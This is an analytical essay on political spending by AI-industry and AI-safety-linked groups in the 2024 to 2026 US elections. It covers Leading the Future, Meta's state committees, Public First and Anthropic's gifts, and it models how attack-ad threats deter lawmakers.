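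In May 2024, 71 House Democrats joined Republicans to pass FIT21, a bill the crypto industry wanted. By then, according to Boorghani's *Fairshake*, the attack on Porter had made the network's strength obvious. Blockport's *Crypto Built Political Machine That Reshaped U.S. Elections* says Fairshake spent about $139 million across 58 races in 2024. It credits that spending with the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on digital currencies tied to the dollar, and with the dismissal of federal cases against crypto companies.

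That probably gives Fairshake too much credit. President Trump had promised to help the industry, and he chose the new head of the agency that dropped the cases. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so he might well have lost without Fairshake. In Porter's primary, the leading Democrat, Adam Schiff, had helped raise the profile of a Republican, who took the second place on the November ballot. Sumability's *Crypto Industry Spends Big Attacking Critics, Boosts Allies in 2024 Races* mentions analysts who thought this may have mattered more than the ads. But even if the ads caused neither defeat, they can deter other politicians who think the ads might have.

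### The lawmaker's calculation

A simple inequality describes the choice. A lawmaker backs a bill if

B > p × C

where B is the bill's benefit to the lawmaker, p is the chance the lawmaker sees of becoming a target, and C is the cost of being one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 members of Congress favour an AI safety bill. Each values backing it as much as an extra percentage point in their chance of re-election, counting both the votes it wins and the satisfaction of supporting a good law. A $10 million attack would lower that chance by 20 points. The break-even risk of being attacked for backing the bill is therefore 1/20, or 5 percent.

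At first nobody expects an attack, so all 400 lawmakers back the bill. Then an industry fund spends $10 million against an open-seat candidate who had promised to vote for it, and the candidate loses. If the 400 now each see a 10 percent chance of being attacked, their expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2 points, twice the benefit, and they all drop the bill. The fund has spent $25,000 for each of the 400 lawmakers whose position it changed.

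The fund could not afford to carry out the threat against everyone, since 400 attacks would cost $4 billion. Suppose it has $100 million left, enough for ten attacks, and picks its targets at random from the bill's remaining supporters.

| Lawmakers who back the bill | Chance that each becomes a target | Expected cost to each | Is a benefit of 1 point enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 percent | 0.5 points | Yes |
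| 200 | 5 percent | 1 point | Break-even |
| 50 | 20 percent | 4 points | No |

The threat works only if lawmakers expect their colleagues to stop supporting the bill. If all 400 held firm, each would be safe enough to keep supporting it, but a lawmaker who expects to be one of the last 50 has good reason to stop too. A lawmaker with strong conviction is also harder to deter. One who values the bill at 3 points will support it until the risk passes 15 percent.

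Rewards, like threats, discourage lawmakers from backing the bill. If opposing it would bring a lawmaker $1 million in friendly ads, backing it means giving those up, even in a seat too safe to be worth attacking. Friendly money also helps decide who holds office. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write new laws.

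### How far advertising moves votes

The risk that attack ads pose to a lawmaker depends on how many votes they change and how close the race is. Ads change few votes in presidential elections. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. A one standard deviation increase in one side's advertising advantage, roughly the size of a typical difference between places, raised that side's margin by about half a percentage point.

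Experiments also find small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly using ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Effects can fade quickly. When Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly varied about $2 million of ads for the governor of Texas, his support rose strongly where the ads ran, but most of the gain soon disappeared.

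In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that ads from 2000 to 2018 had much larger effects in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential races. Voters usually know less about congressional and state candidates, so an ad can tell them something new. The ads worked mainly by persuading people rather than by bringing more supporters to the polls.

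Party loyalty limits persuasion in any general election. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, most of them on direct contact such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that the average effect on general election votes was zero. They found that persuasion did work in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters cannot use the party label to choose between them.

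These findings suggest that a deterrence fund should spend most of its money in primaries. Most members of Congress hold seats that the other party has little hope of winning, so a primary is the main threat to their careers. Primary turnout is also low. If 80,000 people vote, $10 million comes to $125 per voter. A shift of two points would hardly matter to an incumbent who is 30 points ahead, but it could decide a close contest between two little-known candidates.

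Researchers have much less evidence on primaries than on general elections, and few experiments have tested spending on this scale. A committee's record of wins is a poor substitute for such evidence, because a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

### When an attack wins votes

The inequality assumes that an attack hurts the candidate. If the attack wins the candidate more votes than it loses, C is negative and the threat becomes an incentive.

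In the invented example, suppose the ads still lower a target's chance of winning by 20 points, but news about the billionaires behind them brings in donations and volunteers that raise it by 25. C is now −5. At a 10 percent risk of attack, backing the bill gains the lawmaker another half a point, and a higher risk gains more, so an ambitious candidate might even try to provoke the fund.

For this to happen, voters must learn who paid for the ads, dislike them, and care enough for it to affect their vote. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto in 2024. AI is different because people associate it with their jobs, their children and their electricity bills. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the rival safety-linked network Public First, told NOTUS that the industry could not "hope to co-opt a complacent public" on a technology everyone has a view about.

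Some candidates treated industry support as a weakness in their opponents. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the technology industry, and its count includes ads about data centres, tax breaks and Elon Musk. In North Carolina, one ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC. Campaigns usually test their messages first, so the ads are evidence that they expected this one to work, but not that it did.

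Industry-linked committees have more reason to leave AI out of their ads than Fairshake had to leave out crypto, because they risk a backlash. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads, and neither mentioned AI. Koltai found that safety-linked committees also leave AI out of their ads, so the practice is not evidence of bad faith on one side.

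### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest industry-linked network, launched in August 2025 and promised to support candidates who favoured its AI agenda and oppose those who did not. The launch announcement, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (Georgia CEO, 2025), listed backers including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity. The network chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first states.

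The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republicans. Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and was also a spokesman for Fairshake. The two networks resemble each other partly because Andreessen Horowitz is among the main donors to both.

The central super PAC mainly passes money to other groups:

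- **Think Big** spends in Democratic races, and had received $20 million from Leading the Future by the autumn of 2026.
- **American Mission** spends in Republican races, and had received the same amount.
- **American Mission Florida**, a state committee, received $3 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).
- **Build American AI** is a nonprofit that runs ads about issues and does not disclose its donors.

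This structure lets donors influence both parties without asking a Democratic candidate to accept help from a committee that also promotes "MAGA warriors". Separate names also make it harder for voters to notice that the money comes from the same source.

The nonprofit Build American AI started with a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states in May 2026 and promoted them through Build American AI's issue ads, so the amounts do not appear in campaign filings. Build American AI also cultivated left-leaning influencers through outside firms and paid for TikTok and Instagram posts without disclosing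 its role, according to a WIRED investigation described by an opponent in Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

### Pledged, raised and reported money

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $50 million to more than $140 million because they count different things.

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million | Money that donors had committed at the launch |
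| End of 2025 | $125 million | Everything the network said its super PACs and nonprofits had raised |
| End of 2025 | $50.3 million | What the central super PAC reported to the FEC |
| End of March 2026 | About $75.3 million | The same super PAC's reported total after another $25 million |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | The network's own updated total |

In 2025 Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, all but about $300,000 of the first $50.3 million reported. Conway gave another $500,000 directly to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission, NOTUS reported. The $25 million received in early 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In November, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) still listed $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans, so no other donor had given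 nearly as much. Koltai attributes a total of $125 million to FEC filings, but that figure matches the network's announcement, not the gifts in the filings.

Some of the remaining $65 million or so probably went to nonprofits and state committees, which do not report to the FEC. At the end of 2025, the network claimed $70 million in cash, but its three federal super PACs held just under $50 million.

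The announced totals also seem to include pledges. Between January and April 2026, the network's announced total rose from $125 million to a little over $140 million, although its central super PAC alone had received $25 million in new money. The simplest explanation is that the network had already counted part of that $25 million as a pledge. PYMNTS described the launch money as $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from Brockman. According to public filings, the firm's founders have since given their full $50 million. The Brockmans' reported gifts total $25 million, and the rest may have gone to a nonprofit or may never have been paid.

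The amount of money the network announces may deter lawmakers more than the amount it actually has, because they have to guess how many attacks it can afford. Unspent money is also a deterrent. Leading the Future finished June 2026 with $31.5 million after sending $20 million to its two federal arms, and its spokesman said its resources would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

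Totals for "the AI industry" need care because they can combine donations to opposing sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals at more than $180 million. That figure includes Anthropic's donations to the side that Leading the Future opposes.

### The case for one national framework

Leading the Future says it wants national rules for AI. Moffatt and Vlasto said in April 2026 that they judged candidates on their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI that creates American jobs" and protects users, families and communities. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch they warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, said there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national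 approach to AI".

The argument against a patchwork of state laws has some force. A company that releases one model nationwide would have to satisfy every state, so the strictest state could in effect set national policy without the consent of voters elsewhere. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's other main concern, that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. On catastrophic risk, though, the state laws differ little so far, since New York's amended RAISE Act stays close to California's SB 53.

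Critics think the national framework is an excuse. NOTUS calls the phrase "an AI industry euphemism" for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a left-wing advocacy group, told The American Prospect (2026) that the network's goal was "to just avoid regulation of any kind". He parodied its position as supporting a framework while opposing every proposal that might go into one.

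Someone who sincerely wanted uniform rules could support a strict federal law, such as a version of SB 53 with the same incident-reporting rules and penalties in every state. McGlynn's accusation would fail if Leading the Future campaigned for such a bill, even when its own donors objected. The accusation would be more credible if the network backed only bills that removed state duties without replacing them.

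### Brockman's gift and OpenAI

Brockman is president of OpenAI, and news reports often describe Leading the Future as an OpenAI group. OpenAI disputes this. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, it said that the Brockmans had given "in a personal capacity" and that the company had made no donations to super PACs or candidates. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views.

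The legal distinction is real, and nothing in the filings contradicts it. Not all of OpenAI's staff share Brockman's politics. Inc. (2026) reported that employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about the network at a meeting in May, and that some have given money to the opposing side. Sneha Revanur of Encode took the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders.

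OpenAI's interests are still relevant despite this distinction. The value of Brockman's stake in the company depends partly on how governments regulate it, and his position makes the gift more significant than an ordinary investor's would be. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, quoting Wikipedia, also mentions talks before the launch between Lehane and Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. If those talks dealt with the network's plans, OpenAI was closer to its creation than the June statement suggests, though the company could still have had no part in running it. Records of the talks would be better evidence of OpenAI's role than the donor's name.

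### Payments through two Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, filed an FEC complaint against Think Big and American Mission. It alleged that they had hidden who received their money by paying shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The complaint does not concern their donors.

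American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to a single Delaware company, over $10 million in all by May, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). American Mission paid Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big listed Lantern Production Consultants in its filings. The two companies had registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October, more than $30 million had gone through new Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

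A campaign that pays an advertising agency $1 million normally reports only its payment to the agency, even if the agency then hires a film crew and buys airtime. The complaint therefore depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern did real work as independent businesses or just passed the money on. Their shared registration date and lack of ordinary offices are suspicious, but contracts and bank records would be much better evidence. The FEC lacked a quorum in the weeks before the election, so it could not pursue the case.

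In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Campaign Legal Center suggests that the real suppliers may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation. Leaving their names out of filings would also make it harder to check whether a super PAC was independent, because outsiders could not use the filings to look for consultants it shared with a candidate.

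### Meta's committees in the states

Unlike OpenAI, Meta gave corporate money, and it focused on state elections. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which works across the country, and $20 million into Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, a state committee whose name shortens to META California. Two smaller committees followed, Forge the Future Project for Republicans in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*.

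Meta presented the spending as a defence of American technology. Brian Baker, the Republican strategist who leads the national committee, said the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries", Quartz reported. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes the spending more specifically as a response to state AI bills that Meta considered too burdensome.

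State races are cheap. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* recorded five batches of spending by Making Our Tomorrow between 5 and 16 March 2026, worth about $286,000 across four Illinois legislative races. That is about $70,000 a race, which is trivial in a Senate campaign but may be a large sum for a little-known candidate. State legislatures also pass most AI laws, so a company that cannot get Congress to override those laws may try to stop states from passing them.

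Meta held most of its political money in reserve for most of the campaign. By 22 June the tracker had found only $1.9 million in spending and listed the two largest committees as dormant. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that in October Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million. Other technology interests kept contributing in California, Meta's home state. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) calculated that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races.

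### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group backed by David Sacks, supports President Trump's AI agenda. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the group's three directors hold senior posts at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. The third appears to be a fundraising consultant close to Vice President JD Vance.

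It planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose, Axios reported in April. A scorecard makes deterrence more precise because lawmakers can see which votes raise their risk of an attack. Fairshake similarly looked at who had voted for FIT21, but that was a test of support for crypto, which a Democrat could back without backing Trump. A Democrat facing a difficult primary might be hurt more by a high score on Trump's agenda than by a low one.

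## How safety-linked committees answer with money of their own

Donors worried about AI risk first put millions of dollars behind a candidate in 2022, three years before Leading the Future launched. The candidate, Carrick Flynn, was running in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. He had co-founded GovAI, the research nonprofit that Senator Cruz later asked the Justice Department to investigate, but he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. The super PAC Protect Our Future spent about $10 million to help him. Nearly all its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX and was then one of effective altruism's largest donors.

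Flynn came second out of nine. The winner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas, had about $1 million of help from a different super PAC.

Flynn's supporters mostly blamed his loss on his thin local record. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, had never held office, and had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. Bankman-Fried's money made this worse, because voters who knew little about Flynn had reason to wonder why a billionaire wanted him in Congress. Rivals and a local news outlet portrayed him as the crypto industry's candidate, although he had shown little interest in crypto. His ties to effective altruism and his writing on superintelligent AI hardly came up. Bankman-Fried also gave one or two million dollars' worth of help to several more experienced politicians, and the same attack hurt them much less. The supporters concluded that future candidates should build a local reputation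 years before they run.

A Democratic organizer in the district was harsher, recalling as many as three ads in an hour of television, none of which made clear what Flynn had done. By her count, fewer than ten contributions to his campaign came from Oregonians outside his family, while Salinas had more than 750 from within the state.

The other lesson was about relying on a single donor. Protect Our Future backed 27 candidates, and a later review found that 16 of them had crypto sympathies or relevant committee seats. Without a comparison to the rest of Congress, that count does not show that crypto guided the choices. But the suspicion persisted after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some effective altruists argued that no committee linked to their movement should depend on one very rich donor, because politicians know who pays and will feel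 indebted to that person whatever the motive. Public First has the same problem because it relies heavily on money from Anthropic and its staff.

### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, announced Public First in November 2025. Its central organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group that passes money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. Public First PAC is not tied to either party and mainly collects money for the other two. Leading the Future also has a separate arm for each party.

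Public First Action opposes federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It does not oppose all preemption. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) quotes Carson as saying that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. The two networks therefore disagree mainly about how strong a federal law must be before it replaces state laws. Public First Action also wants transparency from the largest developers, limits on AI chip exports, and rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

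Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of election filings, reports $23.3 million of spending by the network across 14 races. More than half, $13.2 million, supported Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for the House. Excluding Bores, the network spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. It spent only about $840,000 opposing candidates. The network has thus mostly protected and rewarded allies, and has made little use of the attacks that deterrence spending relies on.

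Public First Action's leaders have claimed much larger sums than appear in the filings. Carson said in April 2026 that the group had more than $50 million in hand, while Axios found about $2.8 million in the three super PACs at the end of March. In June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The super PACs held about $2.1 million at the end of that month. A 501(c)(4) group can hold money without reporting it to the FEC, so the gap is not evidence of exaggeration. But outsiders cannot check the larger figures, and the same is true of Leading the Future's announced totals.

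The named donors are mostly employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First PAC $1 million in May. In June, five of his employees gave nearly $2.2 million more:

- Peter Lofgren, $999,900
- Shauna Kravec, $500,000
- Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment research until May, $400,000
- Nicholas Joseph, $250,000
- Adam Jermyn, $5,000

These six people gave more than 90 percent of the roughly $3.4 million that the PAC raised that quarter, and the PAC passed nearly all of the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, Axios reported. Donors from outside Anthropic include Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000.

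### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February. It wrote that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". The announcement did not mention any restriction on the money. Bloomberg's headline for Birnbaum's story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, described the gift as money for candidates.

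In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. It gave another $20 million on 21 July and this time disclosed the restriction immediately, saying it covered both gifts and applied to federal, state and local races (Anthropic, 2026).

Public First Action can spend the money on polls, lobbying, research and issue ads, such as the one that asked New Jersey viewers to call Congressman Gottheimer. It cannot use the money to tell people to "vote for Bores" or pass it to a super PAC.

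The restricted gifts can still help the network's election work indirectly, because they enlarge the total budget, of which just under half may go into elections. If Public First Action raised and spent $100 million, including Anthropic's $40 million, its limit on election spending would be just under $50 million, compared with just under $30 million without Anthropic's gifts. By the end of June, the group had sent its super PACs only about $15 million, well below either limit. Anthropic's money can help more immediately by covering staff and polling costs that other donors would otherwise have to pay.

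Anthropic says the policies it supports are not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That argument is fair for the safety rules but less convincing for chip export controls and limits on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model). These measures could protect national security, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

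### How a mistaken belief can deter

Carson has promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". This promise works like insurance, which can change behaviour before anyone makes a claim. In the invented example of the 400 lawmakers, a bill was worth 1 point to each of them, and a 10 percent risk of a 20-point attack meant an expected loss of 2 points. If they believed a friendly fund would undo three-quarters of the damage, the expected loss would fall to half a point and they would all back the bill. The managers of an industry fund might not bother to attack if they believed this too.

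Between February and April, politicians who thought Anthropic's $20 million could buy election ads had reason to expect a stronger defence than it could provide. Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped Public First by making it look like a credible counterweight and attracting other donors. It said the network might be "a paper tiger" without Anthropic's election money. There is no direct evidence that the belief changed any lawmaker's vote. A bluff of this kind also stops working once a lawmaker is attacked and gets no help, because other lawmakers see that they may not be defended either.

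But the network had other money. Public First Action sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter, so the suggestion that the network was a paper tiger underestimated it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. If Public First Action respected the restriction, Vlasto was wrong about the company's own gifts. He was closer to the truth about its people, since Amodei and his colleagues gave more than $3 million to a super PAC whose money went mainly to the committee supporting Bores. Anthropic can say they gave as private citizens, as OpenAI says of Greg Brockman, but they too have a financial stake in how governments regulate their employer.

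### Six reasons a smaller fund might be enough

Shortly after Public First launched, Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, argued that it could match Leading the Future's influence with less money. His *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* gives six reasons, each of which can be tested against evidence.

| Eth's premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The first dollars in a race do more than later ones | The smaller fund gains no more per dollar than the larger one |
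| Voters want AI regulated | Neutrally worded polls find the public divided |
| Most politicians privately agree with the voters | Lawmakers still favour light rules when both sides offer money |
| Spending by both sides makes AI more important to voters | Voters in races with heavy AI spending care no more about AI than voters elsewhere |
| Public First has fewer goals than Leading the Future | Leading the Future spends little on side issues such as energy |
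| A fund for AI safeguards surprises politicians more than an industry fund does | Politicians had already expected both |

Campaign spending has diminishing returns because early ads tell voters who a candidate is, while later ones try to persuade people who already know. If a fund's effect grew with the square root of its spending, for example, $50 million would achieve about 71 percent as much as $100 million. But the smaller fund's advantage depends on spreading its money across races. A fund that puts $13 million into one primary, as Public First did for Bores, spends much of it on voters who have already seen its ads many times.

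Eth's third premise is plausible but hard to check, because politicians have reasons to tell each side what it wants to hear. He argues that they usually share the public's instincts, prefer to vote the way their constituents want, and are tired of technology companies that resist all accountability. On this view, industry money had kept them quiet, and a rival fund would let them act on views they already held. This would not describe a lawmaker who sincerely fears losing to China.

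The fourth premise is about salience, or how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate. Extra salience helps Public First only if voters agree with its position, so this premise depends on the second. Extra salience could also help opponents of data centres more than advocates of rules on catastrophic risk.

On the fifth point, Eth expected Leading the Future to put some of its effort into fights over energy and data centres that Public First would avoid. But Public First's focus has not been that narrow. Its first ads praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for chip export controls.

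In the sixth premise, Eth argued that politicians had always known rich companies might spend heavily, so they learned little from an industry fund of $100 million. A rival fund half that size would show them that support for regulation was stronger than they had thought. Such a surprise works only once, and this one was partly due to the misunderstanding about Anthropic's gift.

Eth also suggested that Public First's donors could match Leading the Future dollar for dollar and so exceed its influence. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so the election results did not settle the argument.

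### What voters say they want

Polling strongly supports Eth's second premise on the general principle of regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of about 14,000 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents rated how far they agreed, "generally speaking," that "AI requires regulation," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Support was among the strongest in the United States, Britain and China. Across the seven countries, people on the left and right did not differ in their support.

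Because it is easy to agree with a general statement, the researchers also asked respondents to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Across all countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was especially strong in the United States, where people also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

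Neither test covered whether Congress should override state laws, the question that most divides the two networks. A respondent who strongly agreed that AI "requires regulation" could support either California's SB 53 or Leading the Future's single national framework. The survey also did not measure whether people would accept higher prices or slower progress in return for safety.

Polling that Anthropic cited in February has the same limitation. In it, 69 percent of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". Some respondents may have been thinking of deepfakes or jobs, and Anthropic had an interest in choosing a favourable poll. Eth accuses the technology industry of getting opposite results only by asking strange questions.

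How much voters care is less certain than what they prefer. *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people gave that answer about government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about a local data centre's electricity use counts the same as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

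Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who has donated to a candidate favouring AI rules, accepts that the subject is remote for many people. He told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that voters are "reasonably preoccupied with putting food on the table". The evidence therefore supports Eth's claim that a candidate who backs AI rules is on the popular side, but it is much weaker evidence that voters will reward the candidate for it.

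### Capped donations and what they buy

Safety supporters also give hard money directly to candidates. A donor can give each candidate up to $7,000 across a primary and general election, so 1,786 people would have to give the maximum to one candidate to match the $12.5 million that Brockman gave Leading the Future in 2025. But the law does not limit how many candidates a person may support. Eighteen people who each gave the maximum to 100 candidates would give $700,000 apiece, or $12.6 million in total.

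Anthropic employees had made 302 donations totaling more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, which implies there were about 70 of them, and the largest donor gave over $146,000 across several campaigns. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there appeared to work on safety.

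Much of the money went to two candidates. Mission Local found that by the end of June, 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given almost $200,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress in San Francisco. OpenAI employees gave the two men another $179,000.

A dollar of hard money, which goes directly to a campaign, can buy more than a dollar given to a super PAC. The campaign chooses how to spend it and can hire organizers or hold rallies as well as run ads. A super PAC has to pay its own staff and guess what the campaign needs, and it can embarrass the candidate it is trying to help. Candidates also pay less for airtime, because federal law entitles them to a station's lowest rate in the last 45 days before a primary and the last 60 before a general election, while super PACs pay market rates.

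A reader of Transformer pointed out that AI-related super PACs had already spent $25 million, so hard money would have to be about 20 times as efficient to have equal influence. The ratio is closer to 28. The comparison is not quite fair, because the $25 million includes spending by safety-linked super PACs, and a donor deciding where to put the next $7,000 only needs to know which use does more good. The reader is right about the difference in scale, though. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about 52 times as much supporting Bores as Anthropic's employees gave him directly. Capped donations are probably the best use of a supporter's first $7,000, but they cannot replace a super PAC in a race where the other side is spending millions.

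Anthropic's corporate PAC is smaller still. The company registered AnthroPAC in April 2026 to support candidates from both parties with voluntary staff contributions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). By late May it had raised $119,019 and had not chosen any candidates. That is enough to give 11 candidates the legal maximum in both a primary and a general election.

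### Guardrails Alliance and other committees

The Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with money from technology workers, labour unions and parents. It started with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Thomas said the aim was to give a political home to people who feared the industry's influence, not to match Leading the Future "dollar for dollar". The group's super PAC and 501(c)(4) arm had together raised $11.7 million by October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Some Democrats object that the group opposes members of their own party.

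Other donors backed committees devoted to a single race. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $790,000 to DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI gave it $200,000. A government accountability group said DREAM NYC's ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. A separate pro-Bores committee took $3.5 million from a crypto billionaire, a kind of backing that had badly hurt Flynn four years earlier.

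Safety groups and individual donors had spent a total of $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October, according to figures given to Curi. Several donors told her they were reacting to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, said he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's plans. He did not want "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence. He has given to candidates in both parties.

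Staff may have had more influence inside their companies than through their donations. Curi reported that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt at OpenAI. More than 3,500 people would each have to give one candidate the maximum to offset a gift of that size.

### The dark-money objection

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but does not name its donors. Transformer calculated in April that at least $5.5 million from donors the public could not identify had passed through the group to its super PACs. Anthropic was the only publicly named donor, and its money could not have been part of that sum. Transfers in the next quarter bring the total to about $15 million, roughly two-thirds of the spending that Citation Needed counted. A New Yorker who saw an ad for Bores could look up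 Jobs and Democracy PAC and find Public First Action listed as a major donor, but could not trace the money further.

The group declined to discuss its donors. Cohen, who gave openly, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) group in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common and lawful, but obeying the law is a weak defense for a group that asks companies to do more than the law requires.

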